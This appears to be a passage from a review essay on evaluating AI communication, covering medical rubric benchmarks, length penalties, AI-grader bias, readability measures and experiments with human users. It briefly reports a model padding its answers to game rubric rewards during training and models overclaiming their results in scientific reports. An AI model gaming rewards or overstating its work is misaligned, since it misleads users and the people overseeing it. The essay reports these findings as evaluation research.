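*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint keeps bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A response earns 10 points for telling the user in the first one or two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. The response in the example mentioned fluids, gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call anyone, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. A model's overall score is its average over all cases, with anything below 0 counted as 0.

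Every criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality. The last covers whether a response is well structured, suitably technical and easy for the intended user to understand, which is close to the definition of communication quality used here. But this category makes up a small part of the test. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of the conversations with patients for use in Japan, and about 7% of its 1,022 criteria concern communication. If points were spread evenly over the criteria, a model that went from meeting half of the communication criteria to all of them would gain less than four points out of 100.

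A model's communication score leaves out some of what HealthBench measures about how well it communicates, because some criteria in other categories also concern communication. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, the requirement that an emergency referral appear early and clearly is classified under completeness. Context awareness includes noticing whether the user is a patient or a doctor, which is part of audience calibration.

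On the 1,000 hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues' own medical assistant, DR. INFO, scored 0.75 for communication and 0.73 for accuracy, but 0.62 for context and 0.58 for completeness. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that two small medical models were weakest in context awareness and instruction following, and Hisada and colleagues also found that context awareness was a main weakness of the 18 models they tested. These results suggest that models are better at writing a clear medical answer than at fitting it to the person asking. However, each category has different criteria, and those for communication may be easier to meet.

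Hisada and colleagues ranked 18 models by conversational delivery and by medical knowledge, and report that the two rankings differed. This is evidence against using a medical exam score to choose a model that explains things well to patients.

Rubrics can also encourage longer answers, because each additional point in a response is another chance to meet a criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training on rubric scores. Longer responses met more of the criteria for including something, but length had almost no relation to whether they met the criteria for leaving something out.

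Training on rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on human-written health rubrics averaged 425 tokens per answer, down from 683 before training. The effect on length probably depends on which criteria the rubric contains and how the training uses them.

HealthBench Professional, a later version based on real chats with clinicians, subtracts points for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a medical model, gives the formula:

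adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000).

On a scale of 0 to 100, a response loses about 3 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and shorter responses gain points. The report also applies a stronger penalty to the hard conversations from the original HealthBench. KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters there and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700, so the adjustment lowered KMed-31B's score by roughly 16 points and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 2. This turned KMed-31B's narrow lead, about 42 to 39, into a large deficit, 25 to 41. The choice of penalty affected this comparison more than the difference in what the two models' answers contained.

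Any particular length penalty is hard to justify without evidence from readers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets its neutral point at the median length of responses from ten models, which is 1,151 characters for one group of questions. That median reflects how much models usually write, which may be more or less than a reader needs.

Developers also adapt to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tested on HealthBench Professional. Its responses scored worst, at 0.47, when they were under 2,000 characters, because they left out content the rubric required. Responses of 4,000 to 5,000 characters scored best, at 0.71. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler while keeping doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score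 improved. This is a sensible way to write more concisely, but the rubric determined which details to keep, and nobody checked whether readers understood the shorter version better.

### Communication scores in scientific work

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) scores communication separately in a wider range of professional tasks. The researchers gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service, such as analysing a set of gene measurements. Three AI graders rated all 1,602 results from 0 to 10 on eight qualities. The communication rating covers structure, length, register and whether the response is in the same language as the request. A rating of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

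The models averaged 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and every model scored higher on communication. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the models present their work better than they do it. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the graders found in 31.4% of assessments. Overclaiming is also a failure of communication, because even a fluent report misleads the reader about what the model did if it exaggerates the results.

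They also warn that evaluating the prose alone would rank the models in close to the wrong order, but their own figures don't support this. The nine models rank in the same order on accuracy and communication, except that two near the bottom swap places. The correlation between the two sets of averages works out at 0.91, or 0.95 without the two models that often ran out of space before finishing.

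This correlation is considerably stronger than the 0.70 Zhu found between benchmark quality and LMArena rank, and it is evidence that more capable models also communicate better. But the same graders rated the accuracy and communication of the same work, so a good impression of the science may have raised their opinion of the writing. The accuracy rating is also an AI grader's opinion rather than a score against an answer key. The top five models were within half a point of one another on communication, so the correlation does little to help someone choose among them.

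No person rated any of the results. The three graders agreed most closely on the level of communication, where 91% of their ratings were within a point of each other, compared with 60% for accuracy. Brueckner and colleagues explain that judging accuracy requires knowledge of the field, while communication is more of a surface property. That explains the agreement, but it also suggests that the graders rated how the text looked rather than whether a scientist would understand it. Three similar graders could all misjudge that in the same way.

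### How far to trust an AI grader

AI graders can also favour their own writing. Two of the graders in K-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were among the nine models tested. To measure their bias, Brueckner and colleagues took the gap between a grader's rating of its own work and its average rating of the other models, and subtracted the same gap as the other graders saw it:

self-preference = (own work − others' work, rated by itself) − (own work − others' work, rated by the other graders).

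This removes the effects of a grader's general strictness and the quality of its own work. The result was only 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 but 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two graders gave it 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first overall because of its own ratings, and both other graders put Claude Opus 5 first.

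The researchers had removed the models' names, but a grader may still recognise or prefer a style like its own. It may also judge quality by different standards, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Under any of them, a model that writes like the grader has an advantage unrelated to human readers.

Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. When Dubois and colleagues repeated AlpacaEval with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as graders, all three put the main models in the same order. Mistral Large favoured itself more than the other two did, but still ranked itself below them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges of deliberately flawed answers, and report a bias towards style in how the judges treated factual errors. Replacing an AI grader with a person therefore doesn't necessarily remove bias.

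Researchers can check an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tests whether models behave in ways that help or harm users, for example by guiding a student towards a solution instead of just giving it. An AI grader judged 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. Human experts reviewed some of its verdicts, and their majority view agreed with the grader in 83.3% of cases.

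Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. ImpactBench reports 0.667, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases. The grader therefore got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement with the experts.

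Experts don't always agree with one another either. Pairs of physicians judging whether responses met the criteria in Hisada and colleagues' test agreed 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the ImpactBench grader is better than a physician, but its 83.3% is respectable for judgements of this kind.

A grader's errors distort a ranking more if they favour particular models. If the grader is wrong at random in one case out of six, the measured differences between models shrink, but their order seldom changes over thousands of conversations. If its errors usually favour long responses or its own style, more conversations won't remove the bias. An overall agreement figure doesn't distinguish these cases, so reporting agreement separately for each model and for long and short responses would be useful.

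Agreement with experts is also limited as evidence of clarity, because experts and AI graders both already know the subject. The explanation of the medical test that read "Post. = sens × prev over marginal" is an example. A capable model can work out that "sens" is sensitivity and "prev" is prevalence, and can fill in the missing arithmetic, for much the same reason that it can answer the question itself. If it rates the explanation by how easily it followed the argument, it will give a high mark to a text that most patients couldn't use, and a physician might make the same mistake.

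This is an argument about how graders work, and the studies above don't measure the size of the effect. The graders' preference for long responses may partly offset it, since very compressed answers tend to be short. But a length penalty weakens that protection, so a developer who trained a model against a capable AI grader with a strong length penalty could end up with the dense shorthand that ordinary readers find hardest.

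Specific criteria should help, because it is easier to check whether an answer defines "sensitivity" in everyday words than whether it is clear. Telling the grader to judge on behalf of a patient may also help, but the grader then has to predict what someone with much less knowledge would misunderstand. To test those predictions, researchers would need to give patients the same texts and ask what they understood.

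## Measuring clarity and length in the text itself

Votes, rubrics and AI graders all depend on an opinion of the text. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the text directly, for example by counting its syllables, words or rare word combinations. These measurements are easy to make and repeat. But they don't show whether anyone understood the text, so researchers need separate evidence that each one reflects how well readers understand it.

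### Readability formulas

The best-known measurement of this kind is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an estimate of how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59.

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They took 18 passages from training manuals, removed every fifth word and had 531 enlisted personnel fill in the gaps. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half of the participants got at least 35% of the missing words right. The researchers then calculated which weights on sentence length and word length best predicted those grades.

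Here is the formula applied to the first sentence of the advice to the gardener with pink hydrangeas, in both the clear and shorthand versions.

| Text | Words | Syllables | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your soil has become less acidic, so the plant can no longer take up the aluminium that turns its flowers blue." | 21 | 30 | 0.39 × 21 + 11.8 × 30/21 − 15.59 | 9.5 |
| "pH up, Al uptake down, hence pink." | 7 | 9 | 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 9/7 − 15.59 | 2.3 |

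According to the formula, the clear sentence suits a reader of 14 or 15, and a child of seven or eight could read the shorthand. It uses only the lengths of words and sentences, so it doesn't account for the abbreviations and missing words that make the shorthand harder for most gardeners. Shuffling the words of a sentence doesn't change its grade. A writer can also lower the grade by splitting sentences in two, as Kincaid and colleagues themselves pointed out, whether or not this makes the text clearer.

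On the 18 passages Kincaid and colleagues used to fit the Flesch–Kincaid readability formula, it was off by about two grades on average and came within one grade on only five. They nevertheless describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. A passage about when to salute required a reading level of 5.8, but the formula gave it 9.3. Researchers still often use Flesch–Kincaid to judge whether software has simplified a text, although *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey of automatic measures, warns that it can be misleading.

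A readability formula may be more informative when used to compare answers to the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) applies a Spanish readability scale, on which higher scores mean easier text, to answers from models and legal experts. The experts scored 52.5 and the models 42.8 on simple questions, but the gap almost disappeared on complex ones. This suggests that the experts adapted their writing to the question more than the models did, although it doesn't show that anyone found the models' answers harder to follow.

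### Checking the measures against eye movements

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tested 20 readability measures against the eye movements of 638 adults. The participants read 162 paragraphs from newspaper articles, each in either its original version or one that language teachers had simplified. The two versions had nearly the same content, so differences in how people read them came mostly from the wording. For each text, the researchers calculated

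change in score = score of original − score of simplified version,

and the same difference for signs of reading difficulty, such as the average time people spent looking at a word. If a readability measure works well, the two differences should correlate strongly.

Most of the measures did poorly, including the traditional formulas and two commercial systems used in education. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also did poorly when asked to assign each text a school grade level. Their poor performance directly supports the concern that AI graders are bad at judging how hard a text is for people.

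The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words).

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. The researchers used a small language model to estimate the probabilities. Texts whose average surprisal fell most after simplification tended to become easier to read.

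Readers don't always understand a text better when it is easier to read. Native speakers read simplified texts about 12 milliseconds per word faster, but several studies that Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite found that native-speaking adults understood such texts hardly any better. These readers may make up for difficult wording by reading more slowly.

### Wording that slows readers down

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined kinds of wording that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading. They suspected that training pushes models to pack more information into fewer words, so they chose kinds that this could produce.

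| Feature | Example | Why it can slow readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word combinations | "reader-patience budget" | People read words faster when they can predict them. |
| Long dependencies | "The test that the nurse ordered last week failed." | The reader has to remember "test" until "failed" arrives. |
| Object relative clauses | "the book the professor wrote" | The object comes before the subject and verb, an unusual order in English. Leaving out "that" also removes a clue to the structure. |
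| Stacked nouns | "class-time shutdown requirement" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. |
| Verbs made from nouns | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun at first and have to reinterpret it. |
| Inanimate subjects with verbs for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | Readers use the difference between living and non-living things to work out who is doing what. |

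The study covers 14 models. Nine are at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and three from Olmo 3.

Clark and colleagues collected three kinds of text. For chat, 12 of the 14 models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40, with another language model playing the user. For coding, the nine larger models each worked on five real software projects, while a simulated owner asked them to explain their fixes in plain terms. The researchers analyzed only the final reply in each turn, leaving out the code and any text written between steps. All 14 models also wrote essays, 980 essays in total for seven school assignments.

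### Comparisons with human writing

All nine larger models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. Most of them also left longer gaps between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relative clauses without "that" in conversation.

These comparisons are limited by the human texts they use. For rare word combinations and inanimate subjects, the only human baseline was 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. An adult expert might also use more unusual word combinations than these students. For chat, the baseline was film and television subtitles, and scripted dialogue probably has fewer stacked nouns than advice about mortgages, whether a person or a model gives the advice.

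To avoid depending on human texts, Clark and colleagues also compared each model's writing with a paraphrase of it. Software translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which mostly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have said the same thing without it.

Almost all of the larger models used more rare word combinations in the original texts than in the paraphrases. Most also used more verbs made from nouns and more inanimate subjects. They used more object relative clauses without "that" and fewer with it, which fits a tendency to leave out optional words.

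Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whatever the source, so it may account for some of the difference. But texts from the Llama models and the base Olmo model showed little or no change in rare word combinations, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the large changes in the other models' texts.

The differences were smaller in the essays. Dependencies were about as long after translation as before, or slightly longer, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long conversations encourage compression more than a single request does. The conventions of school essays may also leave less room for odd phrasing.

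Some features also matter more to readers than others. Eye tracking best supports the finding on rare word combinations, because these combinations resemble high surprisal. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that a measure closely related to dependency length mostly failed to predict how easily people read. Some phrases that Clark and colleagues counted are easy to read, such as "the job you hate", or "mirrors" used as a verb. The counts therefore show how a model's style differs from other writing, but adding them up doesn't give a reliable measure of difficulty.

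### Differences between models

The three Olmo models are the same size and belong to the same family, which helps isolate the effect of training. The first is a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The second was trained further to follow instructions, and the third, called Think, was trained to reason before it answers. The differences between original and paraphrase grew at each stage, which model size can't explain, and for Think they were as large as for the frontier models. However, base models can't hold conversations, so the full comparison uses only the essays, and it covers only one model family.

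Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of the 21 comparisons Clark and colleagues made, which covered seven features in each of the three kinds of text. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The comparisons are not 21 independent pieces of evidence, because features such as rare word pairs and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the wording is) tend to vary together, but the pattern is very consistent. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that developers can train frontier models to be intelligible. This is plausible, although the study can't show what Anthropic changed or whether the change was deliberate.

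Clark and colleagues didn't compare these features with benchmark scores, but in their data the Llama models and the two simpler Olmo models were closest to the student essays on rare combinations and on both verb features. If that closeness counted as clarity, some of the weakest models would rank as the clearest. These results suggest that greater capability doesn't automatically bring easier wording. They don't show that capable models are worse communicators overall, because a small model that writes ordinary sentences may still explain a difficult subject badly if it doesn't understand it.

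### Training a model with a length penalty

To test whether pressure for short outputs can change a model's grammar, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. Many of the events could be expressed in a longer or a shorter way, such as "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong". Both were acceptable. The reward was

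reward = correct × well-formed − λ × number of tokens,

where "correct" and "well-formed" are each 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) sets the price of each token.

For every event, the model wrote 16 sentences, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. Once all 16 are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so even a small per-token penalty λ favours shorter wording. If λ is 0.01, a correct seven-token sentence gets a reward of 0.93 and an eight-token one gets 0.92, and this small difference recurs thousands of times during training.

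A second setting, β (beta), penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities it had before training. With both penalties, the best strategy satisfies

ln(odds of shorter wording after training) = ln(odds before) + λΔ / β,

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the model originally uses each wording half the time and the shorter one saves a single token. With β at 0.04, the value used in the experiment, the shorter wording's share rises to 56% when λ is 0.01, 68% when λ is 0.03 and 92% when λ is 0.1. If β is 0, nothing in the reward stops the share from approaching 100%.

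With β at 0, every length penalty made the model choose the shorter wording more than 98% of the time in the trained constructions with an optional "that". With β at 0.04, the preference grew more gradually. People vary their wording more, and they tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. A model that almost always omits the word no longer gives readers this help where they need it most.

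With both λ and β at 0, the model's preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random starting conditions, so rewarding correctness alone didn't consistently lead to shorter wording. Training on benchmark-like tasks may therefore not be enough to cause dense writing without some added pressure to save tokens.

The habit partly transferred to constructions that the model hadn't practised. The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", but only one of four unrelated constructions shifted. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", and only when β was 0. Its choices between active and passive sentences and between "to" and "in order to" didn't shift. "All the cookies" versus "all of the cookies" had little room to shift because the model already strongly preferred the shorter version.

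The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It doesn't show that the same process made frontier models write as they do. Clark and colleagues infer this because the experiment's output resembles frontier models' writing. But frontier models are far larger, and the experiment didn't test whether a penalty produces stacked nouns or phrases like "asymmetries that bite". Clark and colleagues also didn't measure comprehension, so the evidence that these features confuse readers comes from earlier experiments with other texts.

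### Longer answers and denser answers

Human-feedback training usually makes responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that increases in reward came largely from longer responses, and that rewarding only length reproduced most of the improvement from human-feedback training. Clark and colleagues therefore think verifiable-reward training is the more likely source of dense text.

Length and density are separate properties, so a model can learn to write answers that are both long and dense. For example, human feedback might teach it to add background and caveats, while a token penalty in other training teaches it to drop linking words and string nouns together. Its answers could then contain more than readers need, in sentences that are hard to read.

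Correctness scores can also favour longer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that wrote more tended to score higher on an automated measure of correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models may include more of the relevant law, or longer answers may have more chances to match the reference answer.

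### Tokens per unit of work

Counting tokens isn't enough to compare how economical models are, because some problems need more steps than others. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore divide the number of tokens by the amount of work in the problem:

overhead = tokens generated / units of work.

For school arithmetic problems, the work can be measured as the number of steps in the reference solution. A model that writes 600 tokens on a four-step problem has an overhead of 150 tokens per step. For benchmarks without step counts, the researchers rank a set of reference models by correct answers per token. They then measure the work in a problem as the number of tokens used by the highest-ranked model that solved it. An overhead of 3 means that a model used three times as many tokens as that reference model.

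Models with similar accuracy can use very different numbers of tokens. On CogniLoad, a test of keeping track of changing facts, o4-mini got 76% right with an average of 6,232 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right with 14,416. Overhead on this test varied about ninefold between models.

The researchers then checked whether the same models were wordy on different tasks. They ranked 14 open-weight models by wordiness on each of four reasoning benchmarks and compared the rankings for each of the six pairs of benchmarks.

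| Ranking by | Median correlation between benchmarks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 0.73 | 0.43–0.79 |
| Accuracy | 0.34 | 0.29–0.78 |

The correlation was higher for overhead than for accuracy in five of the six pairs. A model that used many tokens on arithmetic usually used many on logic puzzles too, even when its accuracy rank changed. This suggests that wordiness is a fairly stable property of a model that accuracy alone doesn't reveal. The individual correlations are uncertain because they come from only 14 models. Accuracy rankings also agreed much better in Epoch AI's comparison, which covered a broader set of models and benchmarks.

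Overhead is a poor measure of concision, though, because it counts reasoning tokens as well as the final answer, and users may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Suppose one model spends 9,800 tokens on reasoning and 200 on its answer, while another spends 500 on reasoning and 2,000 on its answer to the same problem. The first has four times the overhead, but someone who reads only the answers gets ten times as much text from the second. Overhead does matter for cost and waiting time.

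### Extra text that the reader sees

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure something closer to concision. Their test, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a short response: unclear messages, simple factual questions and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. The score is

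excess = max(0, characters in response − characters in shortest answer).

If the shortest answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Canberra" (8 characters), then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (37 characters) has an excess of 29 characters. To score a model, the researchers take the median excess for each of three kinds of prompt and average the medians. They found that median excess varied roughly tenfold across 76 models.

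Comparing a response with a sufficient answer is better than simply counting words. But the full sentence about Canberra takes almost no extra time to read, and a wrong answer of the right length gets a perfect score. The method also works only where people agree on the shortest sufficient answer. They can't agree on one for an explanation of a positive medical test, because a nurse and a worried patient need different amounts of detail.

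### Text measurements in real conversations

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) checked whether measurements like these predict problems in actual use. They analyzed more than 84,000 conversations about finance or health that people in the United States had with ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025. They looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating or rewording a request, and users asking for clarification after a misunderstanding.

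Neither length nor readability had a fixed relationship with these signs, and extra formatting didn't reliably help. The effect of one feature sometimes depended on another. In both finance and health, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests when responses were short, but this link weakened as responses got longer.

Difficulties were also more common when people wanted to learn something, compare options or get a personal analysis than when they were looking up a simple fact. A response with a given length and readability score could therefore work for a quick look-up but fail someone who is trying to learn.

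These are correlations, and a hard question can lead to both a long answer and a request for clarification. Counting repeated requests also misses some of the difficulty users have, because a user who confidently misreads an answer has no reason to ask again, and one who gives up may leave without asking.

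## Experiments in which people work with a model's answers

Researchers can test whether users have misread a model's answer by giving them a problem with a known solution, letting them discuss it with the model and checking what they conclude.

The AI-alone score is a model's accuracy when it receives the full question without a human user. The user-with-AI score is the accuracy of people's final answers after they have worked with the model. If researchers also test people who don't use the model, they can calculate two differences:

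benefit = user-with-AI score − score without AI

shortfall = AI-alone score − user-with-AI score

Suppose people answer 50% of questions correctly without a model and 70% with it, while the model alone answers 90% correctly. The model raises people's score by 20 points, but they would score another 20 points higher if they submitted the answers it gives on its own. A shortfall like this can occur because the model explains things unclearly or because a user leaves out an important fact.

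### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so participants had to decide which facts mattered.

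Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one from the list.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

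When GPT-4o received the full scenario directly, it named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its responses. It mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Participants using the chatbots named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers.

| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | Model alone picks the right care |
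|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 | 55.5% |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 | – |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers were correct, about 48% of the control group's would be. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

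The scoring may exaggerate participants' shortfall in naming conditions. Wrong guesses weren't penalized, so a longer list was more likely to include a match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more than that when working alone, part of their advantage came from the length of the list. The question about care allowed only one choice, and the shortfall there was smaller. GPT-4o alone chose correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for participants with a chatbot. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users wasn't statistically significant.

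The order of the three models also changed from one stage to the next. Command R+ was the weakest at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one in the largest share of conversations, and its users named the fewest. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order at each stage, and three models are too few to show how well a model's score when tested alone predicts its users' results in general.

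Bean and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions predicted how well participants did. They matched 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, to the ten scenarios. Across three models and ten scenarios, the models' exam accuracy was higher than their users' accuracy in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model didn't reproduce the human results either.

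The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Only six of the exam questions were about tinnitus and ten were about bleeding around the brain, so one question could change a model's score on either topic by 10 to 17 points. Random variation of this size would hide a modest correlation. The comparison also mixes differences between medical topics with differences between models, and someone choosing a chatbot cares mainly about differences between models.

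### Benchmark questions with a user in between

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used benchmark questions instead of medical scenarios. The 396 questions, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. People recruited online answered them with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it however they liked, and they earned $0.10 for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

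When the models answered alone, GPT-4o scored on average 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8b. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who first tried each question themselves.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a fraction *f* of conversations, the user passes on the question intact and submits the model's answer, and that all other conversations end with the same accuracy *u* whichever model the person is using. Then

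user-with-AI score = *f* × AI-alone score + (1 − *f*) × *u*,

and a 25-point lead shrinks to 25*f*. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of conversations followed this pattern, which would give a lead of 8.5 points. The close match with the 9 points they observed is partly luck, because the remaining conversations also depend on the model. But the calculation explains why a large lead on a benchmark can mean much less to users. If the leads of today's best models shrank in the same proportion, a five-point advantage would be worth only one or two points to a user, although two models are a thin basis for such a forecast.

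AI-alone accuracy also poorly predicted which questions users would get right. Across questions, the correlation between AI-alone and user-with-AI accuracy was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who answered first. Some of the mismatch is noise, since each question had only a few human answers. But Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had matched the model's accuracy. AI-alone accuracy was even worse at predicting how much the chatbot improved people's answers, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27.

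The way researchers score the model alone affects how far its scores differ from those of users working with it. MMLU leaderboards often require a model to reply with a single letter, and scores obtained this way differed from user-with-AI scores by 21 points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer in free text and then extracted the choice, the average difference fell to 10 points. A benchmark can therefore get closer to users' results without involving any users. The remaining difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o on every subject except moral reasoning.

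Unlike the medical chatbots, these chatbots clearly helped. When people answered first on their own and then again with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Users of Llama-3.1-8b did worse than the model alone on 39% of questions but better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes for users to catch, and they did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%.

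### Why correct answers don't reach users

Users often leave out facts that the model needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In ChatBench, people often asked a related but different question, for example by dropping a number that a mathematics problem depended on.

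A small omission by a user can change the advice a model gives. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants in the UK experiment who both had a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one that it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. It told the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues point out that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, though The Star attributes the different advice to slight differences in wording. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, and GPT-4o could have asked the first participant about it.

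Doctors are trained to question patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models usually start after someone has put the patient's problem into suitable words, which is a large part of a doctor's job. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one.

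Instructing a model to interview the user can recover some of the missing facts. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version, running Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, let users decide what to tell it. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as correct if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that interviewed users were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that didn't.

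The versions differed in how they conducted the conversation, so the improvement didn't require a model with higher benchmark scores. It didn't require a fixed script either, since versions that chose their own questions were about as accurate (72%) as those that asked the standard ones from medical training (78%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the study scored the symptom checker's list of diagnoses, not what participants concluded from it, so it doesn't show whether they understood the results.

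Breda and colleagues attribute the low scores in the UK experiment largely to incomplete or misleading information from users, but the figures for GPT-4o only partly support this. Its success rate was 29 percentage points lower when it talked to participants than when it worked alone, which missing information could explain. The rate fell by at least another 31 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers, after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

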